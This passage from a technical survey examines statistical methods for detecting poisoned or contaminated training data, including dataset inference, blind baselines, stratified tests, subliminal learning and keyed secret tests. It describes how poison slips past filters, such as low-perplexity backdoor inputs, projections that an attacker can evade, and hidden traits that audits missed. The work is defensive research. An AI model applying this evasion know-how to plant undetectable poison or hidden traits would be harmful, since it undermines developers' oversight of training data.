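A test on data with no poison shows how much the background matters. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images. For each image-caption pair, the filter computes six features, such as whether similar-looking images have similar captions and how often a phrase recurs in the collection. It uses these features to rank the pairs in five ways, looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, and decides from the data how many to remove.

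TraceGuard has no outside reference, so it uses the rest of the collection as the background. Across 19 poisoned collections, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The September 2026 study then tested TraceGuard on clean data from CC3M, a large set of web images with captions, and COCO, a set of photographs with written descriptions. It also tested the method on an equal mixture of four sets, including CIRR, a collection for image search.

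| Clean data | Removed when tested alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO, training part | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | not reported | 25.8% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.0% |

The CC3M pairs were not poisoned, but TraceGuard removed eight times as large a share of them when they were part of the mixture. A likely reason is that half of the mixture came from COCO, which made CC3M's different caption style look suspicious. A web crawl combines far more sources than the four in this mixture.

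Some of these removals are built into the method, because TraceGuard removes the smallest share on a fixed list even when no group of pairs stands out. This minimum removal could explain much of the 5% on single sources but not the 41%.

Detection also depended on what else was in the data. TraceGuard found all of the poison from an attack called BadCLIP++ when the data contained one other attack, but less than 1% of it when there were three others.

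### Did a model train on this text?

The fullest evidence on mismatched references comes from a different problem, determining whether a language model trained on a particular text. Authors and publishers want to know this for copyright claims. Models tend to predict text they trained on better than new text, so the usual approach, called membership inference, computes a score for the text from the model's output and compares it with scores for text the model has never seen.

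A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher familiarity score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested a method that scores a text by its least predictable words. Its developers had tested it on WikiMIA, a benchmark that uses old Wikipedia articles as training text and articles from 2023 or later as unseen text. The method's AUC there was about 70%. Maini and colleagues used Wikipedia text from the Pile, a public collection whose creators had randomly divided each part into training and validation data. The training and validation texts therefore didn't differ in date, and the AUC fell to about 50%.

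They also replaced the old articles in the benchmark with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation data. The models had trained on neither this text nor the new articles, so the AUC should again have been 50%. It was still 70%, because the method was telling old articles from new ones.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, a 2022 paper by Rezaei and Liu, found a related problem. When a test correctly identified a training example, it often also flagged similar examples that were not in the training data. Such a test can show that a model has learned a certain kind of text without reliably identifying which examples the model trained on.

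### Adding up weak evidence

Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which tests whole data sets instead of single texts. It needs a suspect set and a comparison set that can't have been in the model's training data, such as an author's unpublished drafts.

1. Split each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A. Most are variations on perplexity.
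3. Fit a linear model that predicts from these scores which set a text came from. This gives more weight to the scores that separate the two sets.
4. Use the fitted model to combine the 52 scores for each text in part B into one number.
5. Compare the averages of the two B parts with a t-test.

The method works for the same reason that an average can detect the contamination in Case A. With 1,000 texts in each set, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is about 2.2 standard errors, even though it gives an AUC of only 53% for single texts.

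Maini and colleagues tested 20 parts of the Pile on Pythia, a family of open models trained on it. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. When they compared two halves of the validation data, which the models had never seen, the p-value was above 0.1 every time.

The lack of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks. The comparisons of unseen text used only 500 texts per set. The researchers repeated each test with ten random splits and combined the p-values by a strict rule, under which ten values of 0.05 would give a combined value of 0.40. Most importantly, the Pile's random division supplied an ideal comparison set, which an author or a developer with web data would have to find.

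*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need the model's probabilities but still needs a comparison set. The method fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its answers change. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares these changes with the changes for data the model was never trained on. The main experiments again use the Pile's random split.

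They also tested GPT-3.5 on BookMIA, a benchmark whose unseen books all came out in 2023 or later. The p-value was 0.00006 for books from the training data and 0.71 for unseen books. A working method should produce this result, but the difference in publication dates could also contribute to it.

### Classifiers that never look at the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much of the attacks' apparent success could be explained by differences between the training texts and the unseen texts. They built "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and never query the model. If both sets of texts came from the same distribution, such a classifier could do no better than chance.

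Some of the classifiers were very simple. One guessed that the model had trained on a text if every date mentioned in it fell before a cutoff. Another learned which words were more common in the training texts. The blind classifiers beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks, six of which are in the table.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
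| WikiMIA | training texts found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Research papers, all earlier ones against one later month | training texts found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, one month against the next | training texts found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | training texts found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
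| Project Gutenberg (books) | training texts found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind classifiers had an advantage because they trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both the training and test parts, the blind AUC fell to 80.3%, below the published 88.0%. When a blind classifier does beat a published method, we can't tell from these benchmarks whether the method detects anything besides dates or style, though the result doesn't prove that the method relied on them.

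The two rows on research papers show that matching by date reduces the difference between training and unseen papers but doesn't eliminate it. When the training papers came from any earlier time, a classifier could pick out many of them just by checking that they cited nothing from 2022 or later. Restricting them to the month before the unseen papers removed most of the difference. But papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a phrase from the template of a conference with a deadline that month.

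Two sets of text can match closely on average and still differ in their tails, which is a risk for tail-sensitive tests such as higher criticism because they look for contamination there. LAION-MI, for example, was designed to remove differences between seen and unseen captions. It takes unseen captions from a similar collection in other languages, translated into English, and keeps a subset that a classifier found hard to tell from the training captions on average. Das and colleagues looked instead for rare signs that could tell the two sets apart, and a few Russian letters were among the most useful.

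Some methods need no comparison set, but their results on a biased benchmark can still be misleading. Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, fine-tune a model on a test set and measure how much the similarities between its examples change. On WikiMIA, their score correlated at 0.999 with the share of examples the model had already seen. But every increase in that share also replaced newer articles with older ones, so a score that tracked only date could have done as well.

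### A false-positive rate needs a sample of clean results

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better benchmarks would not solve the problem when someone accuses a real model of having trained on their text. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text. Estimating the false-positive rate directly would require training the same model many times without the text and counting how often the result still looked suspicious. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because they don't know its full training data and couldn't afford the training runs.

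Researchers therefore substitute other texts. Newer texts differ in date. Unpublished drafts seem a closer match, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they are usually less polished than final versions. Publishing a text also changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles about him.

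They do accept tests in which the tester creates the randomness. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to be among the k most familiar of N possible numbers, so

false-positive rate ≤ k/N

The publisher can claim a rate of 1% if the real number ranks in the top 1%. This needs no reference text, but the number must not have influenced other pages.

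Someone looking for poison has no such guarantee, because the attacker decides which documents to plant and where. The null hypothesis is that a given source contains no contamination in a given month, and nobody can collect that month's web text again without the attacker. A developer can plant harmless test documents to measure a method's power, or how often it finds them, but this doesn't show how often the method flags clean sources.

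### Even one author's posts can fail the test

The difficulty remains even when the text comes from a single writer. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by one blogger, shuffled them and divided them into three sets. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one set and ran dataset inference on the other two. The model had seen neither, so the test should have found no difference, but the p-value was 0.002 with five pieces of text per post and below 0.001 with 10 to 25.

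A random split should produce a fair comparison if the test counts the same units that were shuffled, but here the researchers shuffled whole posts and the test counted pieces of posts as independent samples. Pieces of one post share its topic, so their scores can be correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.2, an average based on 25 pieces per post has 5.8 times the variance that the test assumes, and its true standard error is 2.4 times as large. A difference that the test reports as 4 standard errors is then about 1.7.

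Zhao and colleagues themselves attribute the false alarms to differences in content between posts, which grow when each post supplies more pieces. Under either explanation, a tester can avoid this error by shuffling or resampling whole posts. For web data, the right unit may be a discussion thread or a whole site. Using larger units leaves a smaller sample, since 100 posts of 25 pieces each can provide much less information than 2,500 independent texts.

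### Can a model write the missing reference?

A matched comparison set often doesn't exist. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the source of a data set may no longer be available, so nobody can draw more text from it. Zhao and colleagues tried to generate the missing text.

Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect text worked badly. A classifier using only word counts distinguished the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 76.2%, and a small neural network reached 99.0%. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much too common in the paraphrases.

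Zhao and colleagues' preferred method cuts the suspect text into short pieces and uses some of them to train a language model to continue a text from its beginning. The model then generates new endings for the remaining pieces, which form the comparison set. These endings still differ slightly from human writing, so Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the model under suspicion. If the second classifier does better, the improvement should come from the suspect model having trained on the real text. They report that this method detects training data with high confidence and few false positives.

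The idea doesn't transfer well to finding poison. A generator trained on a contaminated segment learns to imitate the contamination too. The correction also needs evidence from outside the text, namely how a particular model responds to it. A score for poison usually depends only on the text and a fixed scoring model, so the text-only classifier could learn to recognise the poison itself, leaving the second classifier with nothing to add.

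In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (March 2026), Shetty, Haque and colleagues also say that a matched reference is "rarely feasible" to get. They instead use a reference model known not to have trained on the suspect data. Two models that haven't trained on a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict. For one set of Wikipedia texts, the rankings of two such models had a correlation of 0.84, which fell to 0.25 after one of the models had trained on those texts.

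Scoring the same documents with both models largely avoids differences in topic, but the tester then needs a clean model instead of clean text. Shetty and colleagues suggest choosing one whose training data ended before the suspect text appeared. That works for a book with a known publication date, but a tester looking for poison of unknown age would have to guess which cutoff date is early enough.

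### Matching the reference to the segment

The simplest remedy is to use reference examples from the same source, month and topic as the segment. This removes many of the harmless differences but leaves fewer examples. If matching shrinks the reference set from 100,000 examples to 1,000, the result for Case A falls from 4.8 standard errors to 1.5, as in the earlier table of reference sizes.

Matching can also hide the contamination the tester wants to find. Suppose an attacker floods a forum with posts that praise a product. If the tester matches by topic, the test compares each of these posts with other posts about the product, and the sudden increase in their number no longer counts as evidence. The test can then detect them only if they score differently from genuine posts on the same subject. Matching by source and date has a similar drawback, since a reference from the same site and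 month may contain the same poison.

Zhang and colleagues describe the corresponding problems in membership inference. If a researcher compares texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date, the result provides no evidence about older texts. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Or the developer may have collected that source long before the cutoff, in which case the model trained on none of the compared texts and there are no training texts to detect.

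### Testing like against like

Stratified testing keeps more of the data. The tester divides both the segment and the reference into groups, or strata, such as news articles and forum posts. The test compares scores only within each stratum and then combines the results. If stratum k has n_k segment examples and m_k reference examples, and the segment's average there is higher by d_k, the combined result in standard errors is

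z = Σ w_k d_k / √(Σ w_k), where w_k = n_k m_k / (n_k + m_k)

This assumes that scores within each stratum have a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weights is the effective sample size from the previous section, added up over the strata.

Suppose forum posts normally score 0.5 standard deviations higher than news articles. Forum posts make up 50% of a segment of 10,000 examples but only 40% of a reference of the same size, and news articles make up the rest of each. This difference raises the segment's average by 0.05, as the topic difference did at the start of this section, and a plain comparison gives a false signal of 3.5 standard errors. The stratified result averages zero, because forum posts have the same average score in the segment as in the reference, and so do news articles. Stratifying barely reduces the test's sensitivity here, since the effective sample size falls only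 from 5,000 to about 4,950.

The effective sample size shrinks much more when the segment and the reference have little in common. If forum posts make up 90% of the segment but only 10% of the reference, the effective sample size is 1,800. The result for Case A, with its contamination spread evenly over the strata, falls from 3.5 standard errors to 2.1. A stratum with no reference examples gets a weight of zero, so the test can't detect contamination there.

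Dividing the data into small strata weakens tests of the tail more. The tester can convert each score into a p-value within its own stratum and then run higher criticism on the pooled p-values. But with 500 reference examples in a stratum, no p-value can be below 1/501, or about 0.2%. In Case B, the best evidence lies above a score of 3.35, which only 0.04% of clean examples exceed. A stratum would need about 2,500 reference examples to contain, on average, one above that score.

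Stratifying corrects only for features that the tester has recorded. Dates and languages are fairly easy to record, but a tester can easily miss a change in a filter's settings or a gradual change in writing style. Finer strata also leave less data for each comparison.

### Measuring how much clean segments differ

To account for the remaining harmless differences, the tester can check whether a segment differs from the reference by more than clean segments usually do, rather than by more than sampling error. This requires a collection of segments believed to be clean, preferably of the same kind as the one under test.

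Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of the true averages of clean segments, after allowing for sampling error. The result for a segment of n examples becomes

z = (segment average − usual clean average) / √(τ² + 1/n)

With τ = 0.05, the contamination in Case A shifts the average by about 1 standard error instead of 5. Adding examples hardly helps, because it reduces 1/n but not τ. The table shows what fraction of examples must be contaminated with a shift of 2 for a 5%-level test of the average to flag the contamination half the time. It assumes the tester knows τ and the usual clean average exactly.

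| Spread among clean segments (τ) | Needed in a segment of 10,000 | Needed in a segment of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.10 | 8.3% | 8.2% |

If clean segments don't differ, a hundred times as much data lets the tester find contamination that is ten times as rare, but if τ is 0.05, the extra data barely helps. Even with unlimited data, τ could be no more than about 0.0012 for the tester to flag 0.1% contamination half the time. The averages of ordinary websites seem unlikely to agree that closely.

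Stratifying and this allowance work well together. If stratifying cuts the spread from 0.05 to 0.02, the share needed in a segment of 10,000 falls from 4.2% to 1.8%. The tester can also use a different statistic, such as the share of scores above 4, and measure how much it varies among clean segments. This works better if clean segments differ mostly in their averages and little in their tails, which the tester has to check.

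Estimating the spread takes many clean segments. One simple method, which doesn't assume a bell curve, ranks the new segment's result among those of K clean segments. If all K + 1 segments are exchangeable, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 clean segments. A developer who tests 1,000 segments with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 19,999, so the method is better suited to checking a few suspicious sources than to searching a whole crawl.

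The clean segments also have to vary as much as the segments under test. A spread measured on encyclopaedia articles would be too small for forums, so harmless forum text would raise false alarms. A spread measured on a mixture of all sources may be so large that the test misses contamination in the more uniform ones. Estimating the spread separately for each kind of source avoids both errors but requires more clean segments. Even then, an attacker could favour the kinds of source where clean text varies most, because more poison would pass as ordinary variation there.

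## Which contamination does a score pick up, and which leaves it unchanged?

Even a perfectly matched reference doesn't help if contaminated examples get the same scores as clean ones. Suppose someone changes the date of one battle in each of 500 history articles. The articles read as well as before, so their perplexity hardly changes. A judge model prompted to look for dangerous content rates them harmless, while one prompted to check dates might catch many of them. The tester has to choose a score without knowing what the contamination looks like.

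### What each score measures and costs

| Score | How the tester computes it | Cost | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A fixed language model predicts the text token by token, and the score is e raised to its average loss | One pass through a small model | Gibberish, rare languages, odd formatting | Fluent falsehoods |
| Training loss | The same average loss, but from a model trained on the suspect data | A training run and one more pass | Examples the model learned unusually well or badly | Poison that is as easy to learn as clean text |
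| Word-frequency ratio | Divide each word's share in one set of texts by its share in another, then add up the logarithms for the words in a text | Counting words | Changes in vocabulary | Changes in word order or meaning |
| Judge rating | A language model rates the text according to written instructions | One pass through a large model | Content the instructions describe | Anything the instructions leave out |
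| Influence estimate | Estimate how training on the example changes the model's answers to chosen test inputs | Gradients for every example | Examples that change the tested behaviour | Effects on other behaviour |
| Distance between representations | Run the text through a network and measure how far its internal activity lies from that of reference texts | One pass, plus storage | Topic, language and style | Differences the network doesn't represent |

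Running a text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 124 million parameters. Using it to compute the perplexity of all the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 0.3% as much computation as training that model. A judge with 8 billion parameters would take about a fifth as much as the training. A tester who only wants to know whether a source is contaminated can reduce the computation by scoring a random sample.

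The reference for training loss has to be in the training data too, because models usually predict text they trained on better than new text.

Influence estimates come closest to measuring what the developer cares about, which is the effect of an example on the model. The usual formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The gradients ∇L show how the loss on each input changes with the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The result estimates how much the loss on the test input would rise if training gave the example slightly more weight.

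Working with the inverse of H takes a lot of computation, even with good approximations. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) reports that scoring 1,000 examples for a very small language model, using six rewritings of the test inputs, took up to four hours on one high-end graphics processor. At four hours per 1,000 examples, 100 million documents would take about 45 years.

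Li's method computes each training example's influence on some test sentences before and after reversing the meaning of those sentences. The influence of an ordinary example should change sign, while that of a poisoned one should stay the same. In a set of 1,000 examples that included 33 poisoned ones, the method found all 33 with one way of reversing the meaning, but only 3.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 3.3% if it had flagged every example.

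Combining six rewritings worked much better. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across rewritings found all 33 poisoned examples, with about 17 false alarms. Requiring agreement between different kinds of rewriting found about 30, with no false alarms. The original idea was to look for influence that stays the same, but the first rule flags influence that varies, so it is hard to say why this worked. A tester therefore can't be sure that either rule would work on a different kind of poison.

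### Poison with unusually low scores

Perplexity filters usually remove text with high perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads badly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on three tasks. They scored equal numbers of poisoned and clean inputs with GPT-2 and set the limit to flag at most 5% of the clean ones. The AUC here is the chance that a random poisoned input has a higher perplexity than a random clean one.

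| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUC | Poisoned inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Open-ended questions | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The filter failed because it screened for high perplexity, but in the tweet task a poisoned input had lower perplexity than a clean one about 90% of the time.

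A comparison of whole distributions could detect this. Suppose 5% of a segment of 10,000 texts were like the poisoned tweets and the rest were like the clean ones. In a Mann-Whitney test against a clean reference of the same size, the segment's scores would be about 4.9 standard errors too low. A two-sided test at the 5% level would flag the segment, because its threshold is 1.96 standard errors in either direction, but a one-sided test for raised scores would not.

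With 1% contamination, the difference would be about 1 standard error, and the tester would need about 40,000 texts in each set to detect it half the time. Contamination would be much harder to detect with the multiple-choice task, where even 5% would lower the scores by only about 1 standard error with 10,000 texts in each set.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests detect deviations in either direction. Higher criticism, as defined earlier, detects only an excess of high scores, but the tester can run it separately on each tail, each at half the false-positive rate.

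Wu and colleagues also tried filtering by training loss, measured after two passes of fine-tuning on the poisoned data. Flagging answers with high loss failed again, with AUCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. In the last two tasks, nearly every poisoned answer had a lower loss than every clean one. Flagging low losses instead would have separated them almost perfectly, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may help.

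These results come from a single training run per task. The equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples also make the problem easier than it would be in practice. If only one example in 1,000 were poisoned, a few unusually easy clean examples in every hundred would greatly outnumber the poisoned ones.

Harmless differences in topic or format can also lower a segment's perplexity, so a two-sided test still needs the matching and stratifying described in the previous section.

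### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Instruct a language model, called the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, called the student, on these lists.
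4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal more than does a control student trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats this experiment by Cloud and colleagues and extends it to other traits. In the most striking case it reports, about 78% of a student's answers named one politician, compared with 0.06% of the control student's.

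The effect was weaker when the data were chess moves, and almost absent in one of the three models. For a few animals the effect reversed, and the student named the animal less often than the control student did.

Word frequencies did not usefully distinguish the two kinds of teacher. Both favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, to nearly the same extent. A simple classifier trained to tell their lists apart reached an AUC of only 0.53, which van der Weijden and colleagues regard as no meaningful separation.

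An AUC of 0.53 is close to chance for single lists, but it could still be enough to detect a difference between whole data sets. With 10,000 new lists of each kind, it would be about 7 standard errors above chance. But the tester would need a reference from the same model with the same prompts, because a small difference in settings could produce a signal of this size. If only 1% of a segment came from the panda-loving teacher, the tester would need about 7 million lists in each set to detect it half the time. Even then, the tester would not learn from the result that the trait was a love of pandas.

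A judge model is unlikely to help, because there may be nothing meaningful in the lists to notice. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original experiments had already tried a language model as judge, and it didn't identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. If the lists encoded the trait through meaningful associations, noise should have weakened the effect. Their explanation is that the link between animals and numbers is mostly an accident of the model's own weights, which the student shares.

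This suggests computing the score with the student's original model. Hadley and Gultepe found that that model's average gradient on the lists correlated with the teacher's trait, but its internal activity on them did not. They found this correlation for teachers whose trait came from a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity, rather than from an instruction.

#### Screening before training

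*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) studied whether a developer can predict the transfer before training the student. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a screen made this possible. The screen computes the first update that the data would make to the student's weights, then measures the angle between this update and the direction the teacher's weights moved during its own training. This angle predicted how much the student would learn (rank correlation of about 0.95) and separated cases with transfer from cases without it (AUC of 0.997).

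The screen needs the teacher's weights, which a developer who buys or downloads data may not have. It also didn't transfer to language models. When the trait was a preference for a single word, transfer of the trait didn't depend on the shared starting weights that the screen relies on, and in one model family the screen's scores were no better than chance. Madl could still find such preferences after training by looking for words whose probability had risen unusually far.

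A tendency to agree with the user's false statements was harder to detect. The student picked up about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit missed the tendency in two model families. Madl concludes that none of the naturally occurring forms of transfer in the study has a validated screen that can be run before training. More generally, some poisoned data have survived data-level defences.

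#### Comparing many data sets from one teacher

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (October 2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take a different approach that needs neither a clean reference nor prior knowledge of the trait. They assume that a teacher leaves the same trait in everything it writes but passes on different skills from task to task.

1. Have one teacher generate data sets for several different tasks.
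2. Fine-tune the same original model separately on each data set, and record how its weights change.
3. Look for a direction in which all the changes agree, by dividing the average change by how much it varies between data sets.

Suppose the change along a direction that represents a skill averages 10 but has a standard deviation of 5, because some tasks use the skill much more than others. The change along the trait's direction averages only 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 10/25 = 0.4 for the skill and 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait. A plain average would mostly point towards the skill, while the adjusted one points almost entirely towards the trait. (The actual method also accounts for correlations between directions.)

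Egan and colleagues tested this on one 7-billion-parameter model and ten tasks, including number lists, program code and news summaries. They removed references to the animals using fixed rules and a judge model, GPT-4.1, but the preference still passed to the student in every task for at least some animals. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from the weight change eliminated the preference with little loss of skill at the task. When they pushed the model far along the direction, it started to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a tester can discover the trait without guessing it first.

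The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the tester has to check what the direction does. It also requires a separate fine-tuning run for each data set. In the experiments, every data set came entirely from a teacher with the same instruction. The results provide little evidence about contamination that makes up 1% of a data set, or about a trait that appears only in certain situations.

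### Can one test catch every kind of poison?

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every test does no better than a coin toss on some combination of clean data and poison. This is true even though the tester has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, and the poisoned distribution must differ from the clean one by at least a fixed amount. The tester doesn't know what the poison looks like. A tester who knows less, such as one who has only a clean sample or only the finished model, can't do better.

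Poison can be hard to detect even when its distribution is very different from that of the clean data. Suppose clean examples are whole numbers from one to a trillion, all equally likely. The attacker secretly picks half of these numbers at random and draws the poison only from them. Half of the clean numbers then never occur in the poison, but 10,000 poisoned numbers look just like 10,000 clean ones to anyone who doesn't know which half the attacker picked.

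The only clue is that repeated numbers are twice as common in the poison. Repeats are rare until the sample approaches a million, the square root of a trillion. The general bound for finite sets of examples also grows with the square root of the number of possible examples. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing a 5% error rate would take about 10²³⁵ training examples if the poison differs from clean data as much as it does here.

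A score avoids this problem by reducing all possible texts to a few values. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible values is small enough. Suppose a judge rates texts from 1 to 5, and the ratings of poisoned and clean texts differ as much as the numbers above. With 1% contamination and an exactly known background, their formula guarantees an error rate below 5% with about 2.7 million ratings. This is a worst-case guarantee, and tests often need far fewer. But the guarantee covers only poison that changes the ratings.

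The theorem by Warren and colleagues, described earlier, seems to show the opposite, that any effective poisoning is detectable. It implies that the poisoned items can't be exchangeable with clean ones. The theorem counts an attack as effective only if the clean data make the attacker's label look implausible, which would rarely happen if the two were exchangeable.

| | No-free-lunch theorem | Theorem on effective poisoning |
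|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | The training data and the exact clean distribution | A clean data set, the suspect data and an input with the trigger |
| Which poison it covers | Anything that differs enough from clean data | Altered labelled examples that change the model's answer |
| Role of the score | None, since it covers every possible test | Defines which attacks count as effective |
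| Result | Every test fails against some poison | The test detects every effective attack |

The two theorems are consistent because they concern different questions. The secret half of the numbers doesn't change any model's output, so the second theorem doesn't cover it. The second theorem also assumes the tester has much more information. Its test compares what the clean and suspect data imply about a particular input, so it reveals the attack only if that input carries the trigger. Someone who has a collection of web text but doesn't know the trigger has no such input.

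Pichler and colleagues leave open the possibility of detection, but argue that any method that works must assume something about the attacker, whether or not its designers say so. For example, the second theorem assumes that the attack changes answers in a particular way, and a perplexity test assumes that poisoned text is easier or harder to predict than clean text.

### What does a secret test add?

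An attacker who knows the exact test can design poison to pass it. In a small two-dimensional example from Pichler and colleagues, the tester projects each data point onto a fixed direction and runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the resulting numbers. An attacker who knows the direction can move the poisoned points without changing their projections. Even with half of the 150 points expected to be poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and did not detect the poisoning.

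Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, propose keeping part of the test secret. The attacker may know the general method but not the key, which is a set of random choices the tester makes privately.

They start with a weakness of the Mann-Whitney test mentioned earlier: equal shifts up and down cancel out. They drew a million clean values from a normal distribution centred on 0, and a million poisoned values, each either −15 or 15. The samples are clearly different, but the test gave a p-value of 0.99.

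The keyed version works as follows.

1. Choose several random polynomials and keep them secret.
2. Apply the first polynomial to every value in both the reference and the new data, and run a Mann-Whitney test on the results.
3. Repeat this for each of the other polynomials.
4. Combine the p-values into one by Stouffer's method, which converts each into a number of standard deviations, adds these up and divides by the square root of how many there are.

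If one of the polynomials is x², for example, −15 and 15 both become 225, far above nearly all the clean values, so they no longer cancel each other out. The simulations used nine polynomials and 50 values per sample, with 1,000 runs for each of four kinds of poison. The combined p-values for poisoned data stayed close to zero, while clean data seemed largely unaffected.

But Stouffer's method assumes the nine tests are independent, and their results can be correlated because they use the same data. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would actually be about 23%. The tester can avoid this by computing the combined p-value from shuffled labels, as in the kernel test.

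The simulations also replaced the whole sample with poison, which is much easier to detect than a small contaminated subset. A polynomial can't increase the fraction of a segment that is contaminated. If that fraction is 1%, no transformation can move the Mann-Whitney result by more than half a percentage point, which is only about 1.2 standard errors with 10,000 examples in each set.

Secrecy isn't needed to address the original weakness either, since a public Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would find a large gap of 0.5 between the two samples. No transformation, secret or not, can separate poisoned and clean examples whose scores have the same distribution.

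Secrecy helps more when the tester hides which score they use. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who doesn't know the direction has to make the poison undetectable along every direction the tester might choose. Two distributions that look the same when projected onto every direction are identical, so the attacker can't fully succeed without making the poison match the clean data. A tester could similarly keep a judge model's instructions secret, or draw random directions in the space of a network's representations.

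Testing along a secret random direction loses some power. Suppose the representations have 1,000 dimensions with equal, independent variation, and the poison differs from clean text by 3 standard deviations along one of them. Along a random direction, the difference is typically about 0.1 standard deviations. The secret test is therefore harder to evade on purpose but much weaker than a test that uses the right direction. Running a public test alongside it, with a correction for running two tests, is safer than relying on either alone.

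Cheng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can submit data and then try out the updated model may learn which examples got past a secret filter. A regular contributor to a fine-tuning data set may get this feedback quickly, while someone who posts text on the web may wait months for a new model. Attackers could also steal the filtering method. In a hypothetical scenario in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), foreign agents break into an AI company and work out what its data filters let through before planting any poisoned data.

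If the tester draws a new key after collecting the data, stealing a key is less useful, because the attacker has to plant the poison before the new key exists. The attacker might still learn which scores the tester chooses from and look for poison that changes none of them.
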